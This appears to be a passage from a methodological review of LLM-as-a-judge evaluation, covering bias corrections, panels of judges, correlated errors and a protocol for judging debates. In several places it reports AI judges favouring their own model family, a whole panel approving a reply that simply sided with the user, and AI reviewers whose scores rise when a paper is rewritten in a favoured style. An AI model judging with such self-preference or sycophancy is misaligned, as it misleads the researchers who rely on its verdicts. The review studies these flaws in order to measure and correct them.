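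Some corrections enlarge the false difference when researchers apply the same correction to different groups. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used Mistral Large to mark biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen when scored against the correct answers, but 12.7 points less accurate according to the judge's marks.

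J measures a judge's quality as the share of correct answers it accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus 1. A judge that ignores the answers scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 1. Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's. A common correction divides the raw difference by J, because random errors shrink that difference. Using Qwen's J for both models turns the 12.7-point deficit into one of about 33 points, which matches Fiedler's result. That result is wrong, but it looked certain because its 95% interval, −49 to −19 points, was entirely below zero.

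With separate human-anchor corrections, Gemma came out 14.9 points ahead. The sign was right, but the estimate was still too large, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points excluded the true value. A correction cannot fully fix the estimates from a judge that barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

The same problem arises when a judge favours debaters from its own model family, because its errors then depend on who is debating. The labelled sample should include enough debates by each debater to correct their win rates separately. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats family preference as overconfidence in one identifiable group of answers. Its method reduced such errors across groups and made the judge's predictions of human preferences more accurate.

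### When the human labels are wrong

Correcting results with a human anchor assumes the human labels are accurate. If the people who judged the 200 debates had undercounted Pro's wins by five points, both corrected results would be five points too low and still agree with each other.

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) question whether human labels deserve this special status. The three researchers and 13 models each coded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, using the same codebooks. Agreement among the researchers ranged from an alpha of 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. In the seven studies where the researchers agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them.

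The models also disagreed with one another much more on texts that divided the researchers. A clearer codebook for one study raised agreement among the researchers from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed more with the researchers when using it. Some disagreement between a model and a person therefore comes from the text or the instructions rather than from an error by either.

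Baumann and colleagues, by contrast, found no link between human agreement on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion. The results are compatible, because Baumann and colleagues had removed the texts on which people disagreed and compared whole tasks rather than texts within a task. Even if a model agrees with people as often as they agree with each other, the two are not interchangeable in a regression, because the model could still make most of its errors on one side's speeches.

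Nakamura and colleagues recommend reporting a range when a text has no clearly correct label. Suppose the codebook does not settle who won 10 of 100 debates, and Pro won 45 of the other 90. Pro's share of wins is then between 45%, if Con won all the unclear debates, and 55%, if Pro won them all. Because this range includes 50%, choosing a different analyst cannot settle which side won more often. The researcher would need a clearer rule for deciding who wins. Disagreement among several models can help find the unclear debates, but people should also check a random sample, because models can share errors.

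## Does a panel of different models remove the bias?

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges, usually by majority vote or by averaging their scores. If the judges make unrelated mistakes, those that are right will often outvote those that are wrong, and judges from rival families may offset each other's preferences. But a panel can't remove a bias that all its members share. Only one study in this section tested a panel on debates; the others used scientific papers, test questions and other single texts.

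### The case for a panel

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed using a panel of smaller models from separate families instead of a single large judge such as GPT-4. In tests on six datasets, the panel outperformed a single large judge, was less biased towards its members' own text, and cost less than a seventh as much.

The debate about banning cars shows when rival preferences cancel out. In the version where the judges named different winners, the X judge scored Pro (the X debater) 37 and Con (the Y debater) 35, while the Y judge gave them 27 and 29. Averaging the two judges gives each side 32 points, a tie. The tie is correct if each judge added two points for its own family's debater. If only one judge was partial, the other judge's verdict was correct.

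Averaging across judges therefore removes family preference only if the preferences are equally strong, and they often aren't. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, for example, some models favoured their own medical answers far more than others did. Adding a judge from a third family, Z, and taking a majority vote avoids ties, but if the X and Y judges each vote for their own debater, the Z judge alone decides the result.

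### How shared errors limit the gain

Suppose each judge picks the right winner in 80% of debates. If the judges' errors are unrelated, a majority vote of three is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). But if 10% of debates mislead every judge, half of each judge's errors are shared, and adding judges can remove only the other half.

| Number of judges | Majority correct, unrelated errors | Majority correct, half the errors shared |
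|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 87% |
| 9 | 98% | 90% |

With half the errors shared, no panel can do better than 90%, however large it is.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the overlap for nine judges on 1,000 questions about logical relations between texts, such as whether one contradicts another. A standard formula converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, r, into the number of independent judges that a panel of k judges is worth:

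effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. By the same formula, a hundred such judges would be equivalent to only about 2.5. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, but if their errors had been unrelated, the expected number would have been less than one. The best single judge did at least as well as the panel. This is compatible with Verga and colleagues' result, because a panel that beats one particular large judge can still be no better than its own best member. Without human labels, though, a researcher can't tell which member is best.

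Judges may share errors because they have similar training or because some questions are hard for every model. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, argues that difficulty explains most of the overlap. Across 27,842 questions, the median CAPA, Goel and colleagues' measure of shared mistakes, was 0.498. After Zinner adjusted for each question's difficulty, the median remaining correlation was about zero (−0.018). The groups of models that failed together also hardly matched the developers' model families.

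This kind of adjustment has a weakness, because it infers difficulty from how many models fail. If every model has learned the same misconception, the questions it affects look difficult, and the adjustment removes an error that a panel would miss. The panel gets those questions wrong whether the cause is real difficulty or a shared misconception. The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that choosing the best model from each company doesn't guarantee independence.

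A majority vote can even be worse than a single judge, because voting amplifies whatever most judges tend to do and so helps only when they are usually right. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, tested 14 models as judges of feedback. They accepted valid feedback more than 96% of the time but caught invalid feedback less than 25% of the time. If 14 judges each had a 25% chance of rejecting a piece of invalid feedback, and their errors were unrelated, a majority of at least eight would reject it only about 1% of the time.

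### Six judges and 4,000 debate replies

Miyaguchi and Johnston provide the most direct test of a panel on debates. Their judges were Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, all of which now have successors. These models judged replies from eight debating systems. Six systems used the same models as the judges, one came from another team, and one was a simple baseline from the organisers of the competition, Touché 2025. Each system gave five replies on each of 100 topics, for a total of 4,000 replies across the eight systems. Official annotators marked whether each reply satisfied Grice's four maxims.

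The judges agreed fairly well. For Quantity, Quality and Relation, the correlations between their scores were mostly between 0.65 and 0.91. Judges from the same family agreed especially closely, with an average correlation of 0.844 for the two Claude models and 0.772 for the two GPT models. A second Claude judge would therefore have added little new information to a panel.

Accurate judges also agree with each other, so high correlations aren't a fault in themselves, but these judges often disagreed with the annotators. In the table, F1 combines the share of a judge's approvals that were right with the share of satisfactory replies it approved. The last column shows the score of the organisers' baseline judge, whose results match those of a judge that approves everything.

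| Maxim | Replies that satisfied it, according to the annotators | Share of each judge's approvals that were right | F1 of the six judges | F1 of approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 57% | 43–59% | 0.29–0.71 | 0.73 |
| Quality | 24% | 15–18% | 0.21–0.29 | 0.38 |
| Relation | 78% | 81–85% | 0.88–0.90 | 0.87 |
| Manner | 52% | 51–52% | 0.66–0.68 | 0.68 |

The judges did better than approving everything on only one maxim, Relation, and only slightly. On Quality, a reply that a judge approved was less likely to be satisfactory than a reply picked at random. No way of combining the six votes could have produced a good measure of Quality, except perhaps one that reversed them.

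The panel also ranked the debating systems differently from the official annotations. The judges' average scores put all six of the researchers' systems above the organisers' baseline, while the annotations put the baseline third of the seven, behind GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The baseline satisfied Quality in every reply, and the six systems did so in 2% to 31% of theirs.

Missing information may explain much of this gap. The debating systems wrote their replies from arguments that a search engine had retrieved, and Miyaguchi and Johnston describe support from that evidence as part of Quality. The judging prompt printed in the paper includes the issue, the argument and the reply, but not the retrieved evidence. A judge that can't see the evidence can't check whether it supports a reply, and adding five more judges with the same prompt doesn't help.

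The panel failed differently in the exchange about the shape of the Earth, where all six judges approved a reply that argued the user's own side. Self-preference can't explain the whole panel's approval, because GPT-4.1 wrote the reply and was only one of the six judges. The judges may have mistaken the reply for disagreement because it begins like an objection, with the claim that photographs from space may not be definitive proof.

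Balancing the model families on a panel also doesn't protect a debater from outside those families. If every judge prefers the polished prose that language models produce, a human debater or a simple baseline loses with all of them. The six judges' low ratings of the organisers' baseline would fit such a preference, although the study didn't test for it.

To be useful, a judge added to a panel has to be accurate as well as different from the others. Seven sets of verdicts from the other team, all produced with the small model Llama 3.1 8B, correlated at only 0.17 to 0.27 with the six judges. But they correlated at only 0.15 to 0.29 with each other, even though they all came from the same model, so their low correlation with the six judges was probably mostly due to noise.

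### Eight reviewers and 1,404 papers

Newer models show a similar limit when they review scientific papers. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei et al., 2026) compared reviews by up to eight models, each from a different family, with the recorded human reviews of 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. A single model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores as well as another person's did, but all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 people. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers.

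Even combined, the eight models also missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that people had raised, much as all 18 summarising models underrepresented unusual opinions. The main measure doesn't count problems that only the models noticed, so it doesn't show that the human reviews were better overall.

Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that when the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to human reviewers' ratings. Nine models then acted as the official who decides whether to accept a paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read reviews by models, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews.

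The second comparison is less convincing than the first. The conference officials had made their decisions after reading those same human reviews, so a model given the human reviews would agree with the officials more often, even if the model-written reviews were equally good.

Models don't always agree this closely. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) had six AI reviewers rate the same 150 papers, and the rank correlations between them ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. Four rated 80% to 99% of the papers "weak accept" or higher, while the two Claude models, Haiku and Sonnet, did so for only 7% to 17%. A majority vote of these six would have accepted most papers because the lenient reviewers outnumbered the strict ones. When a panel gives scores, the researcher should correct each judge's scores for leniency before combining them.

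Panel members with shared preferences can also reward a particular writing style. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers. A debater could exploit a panel in the same way if all its members favored the same style.

### What other remedies assume

Researchers have proposed other ways of using several models, and each depends on an assumption about where the errors come from. The table shows what each would do with the exchange about the Earth, which all six judges got wrong.

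| Remedy | Assumption | Likely result when all the judges are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Giving less weight to similar judges | The other judges are accurate as well as different | Every judge still approves the reply |
| Adjusting each judge towards the consensus | Biases cancel out across the panel | There is no disagreement to correct |
| Training judges on each other's votes | The majority is usually right | Training reinforces the error |
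| Having a second model audit the first | The auditor notices what the first judge missed | It helps only if the auditor does better than the six judges did |
| Having judges debate one another | A judge that is right can persuade the others | No judge starts on the right side |
| Correcting with a human anchor | The human labels are accurate | The labelled sample can reveal the error |

*When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated, so that three models from one family cannot outvote two independent judges. Miyaguchi and Johnston's data show how much weighting judges might help. They treated the six judges and ten simple measures, such as length and readability, as noisy voters, and estimated each voter's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among them, without human labels. When they applied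 this method to the six judges alone, it ranked the debating systems in the same order as a plain average did.

They then added the Llama judges and a correction for related voters, such as judges from the same family. This brought the estimates of which judges were accurate slightly closer to the official results, raising the rank correlation from 0.22 to 0.29 for Quality and from 0.01 to 0.08 for Manner. The method estimated the judges' average accuracy on Quality at 0.687, but their average F1 against the official annotations was 0.244. Accuracy and F1 are different scales, but a researcher who saw only the first figure would have thought the judges fairly reliable.

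Adjusting judges towards the consensus, or training them on each other's votes, can reduce a preference that only one judge has, such as self-preference. But if five of six judges give a speech two extra points for its bullet points, both remedies would move the sixth judge towards the same error. The increased agreement would then make the panel look more reliable than before.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, had a second model audit the first. The auditor received the question and the first judge's full reasoning and answer, then gave the final verdict. It got no warning about bias. The researchers added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that leading experts recommend a wrong answer. The study contained no debates, but debaters make similar appeals to authority and popularity.

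The first judge was always Qwen2.5-72B. When the cue was a false appeal to experts, its accuracy was 66.5% alone and 82.8% with GPT-4o as auditor. When the cue was the user's own opinion, GPT-4o lowered accuracy slightly, from 65.5% to 64.0%, while GLM-5 raised it to 89.0%. A researcher therefore has to know which bias to expect before choosing an auditor, and with a debate that is rarely possible.

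A good judge isn't necessarily a good auditor. Kimi K2.5 was right 82% of the time on questions with false appeals to experts when it answered alone, but only 50% when it audited Qwen. Reading Qwen's reasoning seems to have misled it. Kimi's general behaviour also differed most from that of the other models, so being different didn't make it a better auditor.

With the best auditor for each type of cue, accuracy averaged 88.4%. Kimi's results on the four types average 88.6% without auditing. The two figures may not cover exactly the same questions, but they suggest that replacing the first judge could have worked as well as auditing it. Wang and colleagues designed the method for cases where the researcher has to keep a particular judge, for example because of its cost.

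Debate between judges risks the same kind of influence. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) describes an experiment in which discussion among human grant reviewers increased agreement within a panel but reduced it between panels. Agreement after a discussion may therefore show only that the judges influenced one another. On software-engineering tasks, *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found no consistent gain from methods in which several models judge together. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including a more diverse choice of models and discouraging conformity, but none both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

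Running the same judge several times helps when its errors are mostly random. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes a company that checks the output of its AI tools for schools. The company began to flag a problem only if every run of a judge found one. It also chose new judges and made its rubrics more lenient. Together, these changes cut false alarms by 99%, and the system still caught every serious failure in a test set. The new judges and rubrics may account for much of the gain. Requiring unanimity also suits searching for rare failures better than choosing between two debaters.

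Correction with a human anchor is the only remedy in the table that uses information from outside the models. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a correction based on five human-labelled datasets reduced the largest error to 1.2%, half that of the best combination of 14 models.

### A protocol for the car debates

In October 2026, Google published guidance on auditing model judges. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), it advises developers to check whether a judge gives the same score on repeated runs, compare the judge with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance, and use at least two different models, with a separate evaluator for each criterion. It also suggests that comparing the models can reveal problems without immediate human review. Comparison can reveal a problem that affects one model, but it wouldn't have flagged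 the exchange on the shape of the Earth.

Suppose the X and Y debaters have debated banning cars 2,000 times. Each argued Pro in half of the debates and spoke first half the time on each side. A researcher who wants to know which debater argues better on this topic could proceed as follows.

1. **Choose five judges.** Three come from families unrelated to either debater or to each other, and their majority decides each debate. The other two come from the X and Y families. Their verdicts don't count towards the result but show how much family preference would have changed it. The researcher fixes this rule before seeing any verdicts.

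2. **Blind the transcripts.** A program labels the debaters A and B at random, removes model names and developers' names, and converts both sides' speeches to plain paragraphs. The researcher checks a sample by hand for other clues.

3. **Test the prompt on other debates.** The prompt defines what counts as winning and allows a tie. It includes everything a judge needs to apply the criteria, such as the source of any quotation it has to check. Step-by-step reasoning with separate criteria is worth trying, since it raised agreement with people for some of Soumik's judges. All five judges share the prompt, so a second wording on 200 of the debates helps to show whether the result depends on it.

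4. **Swap the order.** Each judge reads every debate twice, with the labels and their order in the final question reversed the second time. The speeches stay in their original order. A reversed verdict counts as half a win for each side. For 200 randomly chosen debates, each judge repeats both readings, which shows how many reversals are due to chance.

5. **Collect human verdicts.** Two people independently judge 200 randomly chosen debates, with equal numbers for each combination of side and speaking order. They see the same blinded transcripts but not the models' verdicts. A third person decides where the two disagree.

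6. **Correct the result.** The researcher uses the human verdicts to correct the panel's average, separately for debates in which the X debater argued Pro and those in which it argued Con.

The main test produces 20,000 verdicts, and the repeated readings add 2,000. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, a model's review of a paper cost 5.8 cents on average. At that price, the 22,000 verdicts would cost about $1,300, and testing the second wording of the prompt would add a little more. The human verdicts would probably cost much more, because two people have to read 200 full debates.

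The sample of debates that people check needs to include some on which all the model judges agree. Sending people only the disputed debates saves time but would miss every error that all the judges share. If a unanimous panel is wrong in 5% of cases, a random check of 60 unanimous debates has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. A sample of 200 debates will usually include at least 60 unanimous ones.

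Human judges may also disagree. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* recommends a kappa of at least 0.61 between experts, but the two researchers who labelled answers for Awuni and colleagues reached only 0.48. If the kappa between readers of the car debates is well below 0.61, clearer criteria will probably help more than another model judge.

The report on the experiment should give:

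- the exact version of each model, the full prompt, and the rule for combining verdicts;
- the X debater's win rate with each judge separately, for each side and each speaking order;
- how often each judge reversed its verdict when the order changed, and how often it did so when nothing changed;
- the counts behind each agreement figure, with kappa as well as percent agreement;
- how often the human readers agreed with each other and with each judge;
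- how often people overruled a unanimous panel;
- the result before and after correction, with margins of error.

Percent agreement alone would make the judges look much better than they are. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and found that percent agreement on MT-Bench was 33 to 41 points higher than kappa. The judges' ranking also changed between benchmarks, so a judge's good record elsewhere can't replace the 200 human verdicts on these debates. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* recommends reporting contested items separately and having people judge them. Here, those would be the debates where the two readers named different winners.
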